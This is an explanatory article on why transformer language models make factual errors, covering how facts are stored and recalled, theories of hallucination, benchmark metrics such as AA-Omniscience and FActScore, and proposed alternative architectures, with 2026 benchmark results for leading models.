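# Alternatives to the Transformer for Factual Reliability in Language Models

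## What is a factual error, and how does a transformer produce an answer?

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to follow a given text, and it writes by adding likely words one after another. Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Transformers answer factual questions fluently, but some of their answers are false.

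Developers have reduced these errors by training larger models and by connecting them to search engines. Other researchers have changed the design itself, building models that look up facts in a database, keep a running summary of the text in place of attention, draft a whole passage and then refine it, or choose only from a permitted set of answers. The test for each design is whether it beats an ordinary transformer that is larger or has a search tool.

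### From the prompt to the next token

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Frankenstein* by giving it the unfinished sentence "The novel Frankenstein was written by". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer name can take several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into Piet, ro, Men and nea.

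Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that later steps modify. In the first transformer, the list had 512 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose internals researchers still study, has 48 layers.

Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values with those weights. For all tokens at once, the formula is:

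Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows. QKᵀ contains the match score for every pair of tokens, and dₖ is the length of a key, 64 in the original model. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that the model learns badly. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. A language model also blocks each token from attending to later ones, because those don't exist yet when the model is writing. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. In the *Frankenstein* sentence, a head can carry information from the title to the final word, "by".

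The feed-forward part works on each token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward layer multiplies the vector x by a large matrix of trained weights, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix; b₁ and b₂ are trained constants. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that these layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Attention and the feed-forward layer both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at "by" accumulates information from each layer.

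After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. Another softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If "Mary" has the highest probability, the software appends it and runs the computation again to get "Shelley". Basic training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. No step checks whether the sentence is true. When asked about a novel that hardly appears in the training text, the model runs the same computation, and some name still gets the highest probability.

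### Where the author's name comes from

The prompt does not contain the words "Mary Shelley", so the name must come from the trained weights. Researchers call such facts parametric knowledge.

Much of the search for where transformers store facts has focused on the feed-forward layers, whose formula resembles a lookup. Geva and colleagues interpret the first matrix as a set of keys, each of which responds to some pattern in the text, and the second as a set of values, each of which makes certain next tokens more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. The students found a pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television programmes, and another to phrases that end in a time range.

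The link from key to prediction was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the word that followed the key's top example in only up to 3.5% of cases, though that is thousands of times better than chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of these key-value pairs per layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from every pair's top prediction. A fact such as Mary Shelley's authorship of Frankenstein therefore shouldn't be pictured as a single row in a table.

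The 2023 work by Geva and colleagues followed facts on their way out of the network, in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each model they took about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Applied to the novel, their account goes like this:

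1. In the early layers, the feed-forward parts load the vector at the last token of "Frankenstein" with things that belong to the book. In the experiments, close to half of the 50 tokens that such a vector most favoured were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.
2. The relation, "was written by", passes to the final token. Blocking this route cut the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.
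3. Some layers higher up, attention draws the matching attribute out of the title's vector and into the final token. Blocking this route cut the probability by up to 60%. The heads that do the work often hold pairs of subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the attention layers store facts as well.

Later work has made the location of facts less certain. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) added noise to the subject of a sentence, then restored one part of the network at a time to see which part brought the answer back. The early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while the early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The four models they present in detail are small (1 to 1.5 billion parameters). One of their checks, which cut off the attention layers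 in another way, also failed to confirm the Qwen result, though a stricter check then confirmed it.

Even within one model, the location that tracing picks out changes with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) applied the same kind of tracing to three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the results were layers 16, 12 and 20. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already cast doubt on such tracing by finding that the best layer to edit had little to do with the layer that tracing picks out. Researchers had often confirmed a location by editing the model there and seeing the fact change, but a successful edit does not show that another layer would have worked less well.

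Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and in chosen layers they replaced the activations for Merkel with those for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it could do without those layers. For a majority of the facts, the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts had at least one back-up route through deeper layers. An edit may therefore succeed because it interrupts a necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. This means a transformer has no single place where an engineer can correct or delete a fact such as who wrote *Frankenstein*, and several of the alternative designs try to provide one.

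A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use the example of asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that gets this wrong may never have learned the fact, or it may recall the fact only in the opposite direction, from the band to the club. To separate the two cases, they gave models the opening of the original Wikipedia passage and checked whether the models continued it with the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, reproduced 95–98% of the facts this way, but without a reasoning step they could not recall 25–33% of them. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four reworded and reversed questions.

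### Factuality, faithfulness and abstention

Factuality is agreement between a model's output and the world. The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a factual error. When asked for the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, a model named Queen Urraca of Castile. His mother was actually Dulce of Barcelona.

Faithfulness is agreement with the text that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying that the agency rejected it. The summary is both unfaithful and false. If the article had the date wrong, a summary that repeated the date would be faithful but false. Any design that fetches documents can therefore give a wrong answer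 even if it reproduces their content accurately, because the documents may be wrong.

"Hallucination" covers both kinds of failure, so it is worth checking which one a researcher measured. Researchers also disagree about borderline cases. Zhang and colleagues count every statement that nobody can verify as a factual hallucination, and acknowledge that others would not.

Abstention means declining to answer or admitting ignorance. A model can abstain too rarely or too often. The model in the Afonso example should have declined if it had no reliable answer. In another example from the same survey, a user asks for the most popular task in language processing in 2022, and the model replies "Sorry, I don't know" and suggests a search engine. That reply contains nothing false, but Zhang and colleagues list it as a separate fault, under-informativeness. A system that gives such replies often enough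 is useless, however few errors it makes.

### Counting errors

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. The denominator includes wrong answers, refusals and any partly correct answers.

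If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines the other 30, its accuracy is 40%. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave a false answer to 30 of the 60 questions it did not get right. The share of its answers that were false is lower, at 43%, because it gave 70 answers and 30 were wrong.

The table compares this model with other hypothetical models. The last column shows the Omniscience Index of Jackson and colleagues, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers, divided by the number of questions and scaled to run from −100 to 100.

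| Results on 100 questions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 right, 30 wrong, 30 declined | 40% | 50% | 43% | 10 |
| 40 right, 60 wrong, none declined | 40% | 100% | 60% | −20 |
| 90 right, 5 wrong, 5 declined | 90% | 50% | 5% | 85 |
| All 100 declined | 0% | 0% | none given | 0 |

The first and second models have the same accuracy, although the second makes twice as many false statements. The first also has the same hallucination rate as the third, despite making six times as many false statements. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, and Jackson and colleagues admit that such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested on their index. A claim that some architecture "halves hallucination" therefore needs the accuracy next to it, since a design can achieve that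 just by declining more questions.

### What the common tests measure

Most tests of parametric knowledge are closed-book, meaning the model answers from its weights alone. In an open-book test, it can also use an outside source.

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. It began as a reading test with evidence documents attached, and researchers later used the questions closed-book, without the documents. Large models now do so well on it that it is no longer useful for comparing them.

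*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that tests how far a model's knowledge extends beyond well-known subjects. The subjects range from famous to obscure, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and the questions cover 16 kinds of relation, such as a book's author. The kind of relation also matters, because models can often guess a person's nationality from the name but have fewer clues for guessing a book's author.

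*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 1,000 short, obscure questions that models answer without tools. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas and colleagues selected and cleaned the questions from an older OpenAI test, SimpleQA, in which 119 of the 4,326 questions asked about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. At several stages they kept the questions that leading models got wrong, so a score on this test is a poor measure of how often a model errs in everyday use.

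AA-Omniscience has 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. It measures knowledge and restraint together. Models are instructed to answer only if confident, and the index subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one.

*T-REx* (2018) is a dataset that matches 11 million facts from the Wikidata knowledge base to sentences that express them. The usual test takes 34,039 of these facts, according to *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), and checks whether a model can fill in the missing word. The format comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which scored models by how highly they ranked the right word and gave them no way to answer "I don't know".

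*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tests longer writing. It asks a model for a person's biography, breaks the text into short single statements, and computes the share that Wikipedia supports. The score excludes people the model declined to write about and ignores what a biography leaves out, so a short, cautious biography can score higher than a detailed one. A true statement can also count against the model if Wikipedia does not mention it.

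### Why perplexity is a poor guide to truth

Papers on new architectures often report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text that people have already written. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

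Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens carry no fact, so a model can improve its perplexity by learning grammar and style. For example, a passage of 100 tokens might include 5 that are names or dates. If Model A gives the ordinary tokens a probability of 0.25 and the factual ones 0.5, while Model B gives them 0.30 and 0.1, Model B has the better perplexity (3.5 against 3.9, where lower is better), although it is one-fifth as likely to produce the right name. Perplexity also depends on the chosen text, including any errors in it, and doesn't measure what the model writes on its own.

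A large fall in perplexity may well come with better recall of facts, but factual accuracy needs to be tested separately. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), which trains a model to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them, reports perplexity on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and tests factual accuracy separately with FActScore and T-REx.

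### What the proposals change

The proposed alternatives differ in which part of this machinery they alter.

- Some change where the facts sit. A model can retrieve passages from an indexed collection (a datastore) or single facts from a knowledge base that people can edit. It can also have a memory layer, a large trained table inside the network of which it reads a few rows per token.
- Some change how information moves between tokens. Recurrent models, and state space models among them, compress all earlier text into a state of fixed size. Vaswani and colleagues set out the trade: attention links any two tokens in one step, at a cost that grows with the square of the text's length, while in a recurrent layer the cost grows in proportion to length but information from a distant token must survive many steps.
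- Some change how the text is generated. A masked diffusion model starts from a passage of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in place of writing from left to right.
- Some change what surrounds the model, with separate modules for separate jobs, or with rules that limit the answers it can give.

Papers in this literature use the word "architecture" loosely. Cossio, for example, classifies retrieval, tool use and even extra training on selected data as architectural remedies, though extra training doesn't change the network's design.

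Many of the alternatives also keep a transformer at the core. In the simplest kind of retrieval, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested, the software puts a fetched paragraph before the question and gives both to an unchanged GPT-3. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts through four models, some diffusion and some ordinary, and found that the main site of recall in all of them was the early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, though recall was more spread out in the diffusion models. One of the diffusion models, Dream, began training from the weights of Qwen, an ordinary transformer, and so started with Qwen's parametric knowledge.

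## Does the transformer architecture cause factual errors?

A new architecture can reduce factual errors only if the transformer's design causes some of them, and researchers disagree about how much it does. The best-known argument is that errors come from generating text one token at a time. The main competing argument is that they come from the statistics of learning from text, which would affect any architecture. Other arguments concern how many facts fit in a model's weights and what attention can compute.

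### Do errors compound from token to token?

Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained his case against token-by-token generation in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Each new token, he argued, has some chance of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is always e, and errors at different tokens are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

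P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun argues that autoregressive language models are less likely to stay correct as their answers get longer. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an answer with no errors is about 37% at 100 tokens and 0.7% at 500. In an interview, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" but kept his conclusion. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he said in September 2025 that such models "cannot be made factual". He would replace them with a system that scores whole answers and searches for one with a good score.

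The algebra in the exponential error-compounding argument is correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the argument's assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

The formula also needs a definition of a wrong token. "The novel Frankenstein was written by" can truthfully continue with "Mary Shelley", "the novelist Mary Shelley" or "an English writer", so an analysis that counts every departure from one reference text as an error will overstate e. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the related objection that text can be unlike the training data and still be coherent and true. LeCun's wording allows for many reasonable answers, but e must then be the chance of leaving the whole set of them, which is much smaller than the chance of departing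 from one reference text.

Even if errors at different tokens are not independent, the probability that a whole answer is correct equals the product of the terms (1 − eᵢ), where eᵢ is the chance of an error at token i when everything before it is right. The exponential decay comes from assuming that eᵢ never falls. In the *Frankenstein* sentence, nearly all the risk is at "Mary", because "Shelley" is almost certain to follow it.

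Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a reply to LeCun on this difference. They separate k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, and estimate

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. At that rate, a 500-token answer would have 45 key tokens. If each of those had a 1% chance of error and the other tokens had none, the whole answer would be correct 64% of the time. However, this example also lowers the average error rate. LeCun's figures imply five errors in 500 tokens, and if all five are expected among the 45 key tokens, the probability of a correct answer is back down to 0.5%. The two-rate formula gives long answers a better chance of being correct only if the total risk grows more slowly than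 the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly, but acknowledge that nobody has measured all the terms of their formula on one benchmark.

The supposition looks wrong for some kinds of writing, such as a biography that gives a new date in every sentence. The number of key tokens in such a biography grows in proportion to its length, so its chance of containing no errors falls exponentially. But the same would be true if a person wrote it, or a model that drafted the whole page at once, because more claims mean more chances to be wrong. The problem specific to writing in order is that an early error can cause later ones, which Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls snowballing.

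Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The task required no stored facts or planning, but the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This happened with larger models too.

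Errors therefore make later errors more likely, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. But when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, the effect disappeared, even with a history made up entirely of wrong answers. These models are also transformers. Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models, not as inherent properties of transformers.

Miranda proposes, but has not tested, a two-state model in which a language model can go off track and later recover. If it goes off track with probability 0.01 per token and returns with probability 0.1, it spends about 91% of a long text on track, however long the text is. Recovery only partly helps factual writing, since a wrong date stays in the text unless the language model goes back and corrects it.

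An outside procedure can also catch errors as they happen. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used ordinary language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for each move in a separate call, discarded badly formed replies, and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right move with probability p and a single wrong one otherwise, the vote picks the right move with probability

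1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give about a one-in-three chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four would raise that chance to about 99%. Relatively small models without a reasoning stage were enough.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at each step. A model that lacks a fact tends to fail in every sample, which is why, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, voting helps with reasoning slips but not with missing knowledge.

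Errors in short answers are harder to explain with LeCun's account. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each date was only a few tokens long, so errors had little text over which to build up.

### Why good predictors of text make false statements

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) explain factual errors without referring to the transformer. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Systematic facts, by contrast, follow from rules that a model can learn, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

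Their result depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it produces with a given probability turn up about that often in natural text. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The model learns from n documents. Each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and none contains an error.
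2. Some share of future documents will state facts that are absent from those n. To match natural text, the model must give roughly that share of its probability to statements it has never seen.
3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. False ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

An old statistical method, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the size of the missing share: it is close to the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. With at least 99% probability over possible training sets, and assuming that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, the bound is

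hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, about half of what a calibrated model writes about lunches will be false. *Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in this work, that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate and that its hallucination rate roughly equals the share of statements missing from the training corpus. The second claim is approximate, and its error grows as the corpus gets larger relative to the number of unseen statements.

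The bound does not cover every error models make. A published article usually appears in many places online, so invented references are not statistically inevitable, but models still produce them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, and write that other architectures might reduce errors on repeated and systematic facts.

### From generating to classifying

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to all kinds of error, and to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". It shows that a model which rarely generates false statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so false statements are hard to avoid generating when they are hard to tell from true ones.

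They set up a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random plausible errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The language model becomes a classifier by labelling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|. The classifier can go wrong in two ways:

- It accepts a false statement. The model then generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, so accepting many of them adds up to a high error rate.
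- It rejects a true statement. A calibrated model places about as much probability below the threshold as natural text does. The valid statements there can absorb at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest falls on errors.

Adding the two gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. Standard training pushes δ towards zero, because if scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the training loss, training will tend to make that change.

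For arbitrary facts, the formula's error bound depends mainly on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The full theorem subtracts corrections that depend on the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is just under 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to 20%, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

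None of these steps depends on attention, layers or token order, so they also apply to a recurrent model or any other design that learns to match the distribution of text and ends up calibrated. Kalai and Vempala add that writing token by token is not a statistical restriction, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities. It may still be a computational restriction, since choosing the first word well can require working out the rest.

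A model's design affects its misclassification rate because some model families cannot represent certain distinctions. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model has the same input, "out of", so it cannot tell which prompt calls for "her mind" and which for "his mind". Its error rate across the two prompts is at least one-half. A transformer can use the whole sentence, so it does not have this limitation.

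Kalai and colleagues also give a modern example, in which DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The error probably arises in part because the model receives the word as four tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and correctly counts one D. The way a model represents text can therefore cause errors, but in this case extra reasoning was enough to prevent one.

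### Why models still guess after further training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to answer questions helpfully, and they could also teach it to say when it doesn't know the answer. This training can prevent errors that would otherwise result from learning to predict text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala regard that loss of calibration as a tradeoff for fewer hallucinations.

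Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this training. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing can never lower the score. Guessing a person's birthday at random, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has no chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

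They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A wrong answer loses nine points at t = 0.9 and one point at t = 0.5, as in the Omniscience Index. The mathematics of guessing is hard to dispute, but the claim that benchmarks keep real models guessing rests on this survey of tests, not on an experiment with models trained under different scoring.

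Tests that score only accuracy reward guessing, whatever the model's architecture. Adding a search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because a model that searches and finds nothing can still raise its score by guessing. On such tests, a new architecture could do well by guessing more, and one that is better at judging when to abstain could look worse than the transformer it replaces.

### How many facts fit in the weights

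A model has to store even the facts that appear often in its training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much transformers can store. They trained models only on generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. Because they knew how much information the facts contained, they could use a model's accuracy to calculate how much it had stored.

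The models stored about two bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, compared with about one bit after 100 exposures. A full birth date in these biographies is one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, so at two bits per parameter it takes up the equivalent of eight parameters. At the same rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store an estimated 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

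Some estimates of the required model size are higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites later work that found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but also a study that estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would require about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The figures cover different facts and different amounts of training, so they don't directly contradict one another.

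Changing the transformer's internal design had little effect on how much the models stored. GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs all stored close to two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, even when Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs, a gap Allen-Zhu and Li traced to a type of feed-forward layer in those designs that is harder to train. The training data had a much larger effect. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

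All of these variants were transformers, so the experiments do not rule out that another design could store more than two bits of knowledge per parameter. But a parameter stored in 8 bits cannot hold more than 8 bits of knowledge, so at that precision no design could store more than four times as much. Replacing attention with a recurrent layer changes how information moves between tokens, but the model still stores facts in its parameters and is subject to the same limit.

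In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise. The later version of their paper, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, contrasts this limit with a construction that lets a model of fixed size recall an unlimited number of facts by querying an outside store. In controlled experiments, models that used the tool consistently beat models that memorised. *T1* (2025) similarly proves that a model with a tool for checking sums does not need to memorise any of the addition table.

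*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) cites the capacity limit and the lookup theorem as reasons to train a model to query a knowledge base. It also notes that a model can ignore what it retrieves or blend it with what it has memorised. The theorem concerns how many facts a model can access, and does not guarantee that the knowledge base is correct or that the model uses it faithfully.

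Limited storage capacity is also a weaker explanation for errors in the largest models. Calderon and colleagues found that these models often fail to recall facts they have stored, and more capacity would not help with those facts. Limited capacity best explains errors in small models and errors about rare facts.

### Theorems about what models cannot do

Some theorems seem to settle the question by proving that hallucination is unavoidable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use diagonalisation in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They list all the models of some computable kind, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on one question, from the second model's answer on another, and so on, so that every model on the list is wrong about at least one question.

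The proof covers transformers and any computable replacement for them, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It also does not establish how often errors occur, since a model wrong on one question in a trillion would satisfy the theorem. Its definition of hallucination includes any answer other than the true one, even "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the broader claim that errors are inevitable. A program that answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. It is not a calibrated model of natural text and cannot write an essay, but it shows that errors are inevitable only under conditions that a designer can choose to drop. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a ceiling for any model on a generative task and treats the decline over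 long outputs as a separate problem.

Other theorems are specifically about transformers. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study function composition, such as finding a person's grandmother by finding a parent and then that parent's mother. They prove that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably once the number of people is large enough, because the heads cannot carry enough information between tokens. Their results for deeper networks depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory.

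*Faith and Fate* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by showing how errors compound. If each step of a calculation fails independently with a fixed probability, the probability of a wrong final result approaches 1 exponentially as steps are added, unless wrong steps often happen to lead back to the right answer. The proof depends on the error rate per step, not on any property of attention.

Both results apply less in practice when the model reasons in writing, because it can record the intermediate answer and read it back. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn when it had to answer directly, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176. A hybrid model, Qwen3-Next, outperformed larger models that used only standard attention. Architecture may therefore matter for such tasks, though the models also differed in other ways.

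*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes errors more directly to attention. In tasks with many similar tokens, such as long arithmetic, attention may fail to pick out the right one. In tests on DeepSeek R1 and Gemini models, a formula based on this idea matched observed error rates in several cases, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm. These errors occur in handling material already in the prompt or the model's working, so they are more relevant to faithfulness than to recall of facts, such as who wrote a book.

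### What a better architecture should achieve

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of improvement over a matched baseline, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data.

| Suspected cause | What a new design should improve | Where the advantage should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Early errors lead to later ones | Long answers, if the model can revise what it has written | Answers of one or two words |
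| Facts seen only once in training | Errors on rare facts, by abstaining or consulting a source | Facts that training text repeats often |
| Limited room in the weights | Facts recalled per parameter, by storing them elsewhere | Models large enough to hold the facts tested |
| Limits of attention | Multi-step questions, and long texts with many similar items | Cases where the transformer can reason in writing or use a tool |
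| Grading that rewards guessing | Nothing, unless the training rewards change too | Everywhere |

SimpleQA Verified questions have short answers, so a design that avoids token-by-token generation could show no gain on them even if LeCun is right. Biographies scored with FActScore would test his argument more fairly. A test of the storage argument has to include a transformer with a search tool for comparison, because that transformer can also keep its facts outside the weights.

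## How often do large transformers get facts wrong today, and what is a fair comparison?

A new design should be compared with the leading models of late 2026. Their developers publish few details, but these models are probably all transformers or close variants. When four of the best answered hard factual questions from memory, they got between about 2% and about 22% wrong.

### Closed-book scores in late 2026

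The most useful recent results come from Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind AA-Omniscience. In October 2026 the company revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones, and correcting ambiguous or mistaken ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*), and models scored 2 points lower on it on average.

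The table draws on two Artificial Analysis sources, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the results page *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "Net score" is a newer name for the Omniscience Index. A model with accuracy A and hallucination rate H gets H(1 − A) of all questions wrong, and its net score is A − H(1 − A). Values marked with a tilde are calculated from the published ones using these formulas.

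| Model (reasoning setting) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | ~22% | ~10% | ~69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ~65% | ~17% | ~17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | ~5% | ~37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | ~2% | ~50% | 4% | 46 |

The questions are specialised and difficult, so these figures overstate how often the models err in everyday use. Extra reasoning makes little difference at the top settings. Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly at its highest setting and 67% at the next highest.

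OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The previous Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra is also second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, which matters because the hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model doesn't get right that it answers wrongly. The rate can therefore rise as accuracy improves, even if the number of wrong answers stays the same. On the older version of the test, GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a hallucination rate of 51%, or about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that got 68% right with a rate of 59% would also give about 19.

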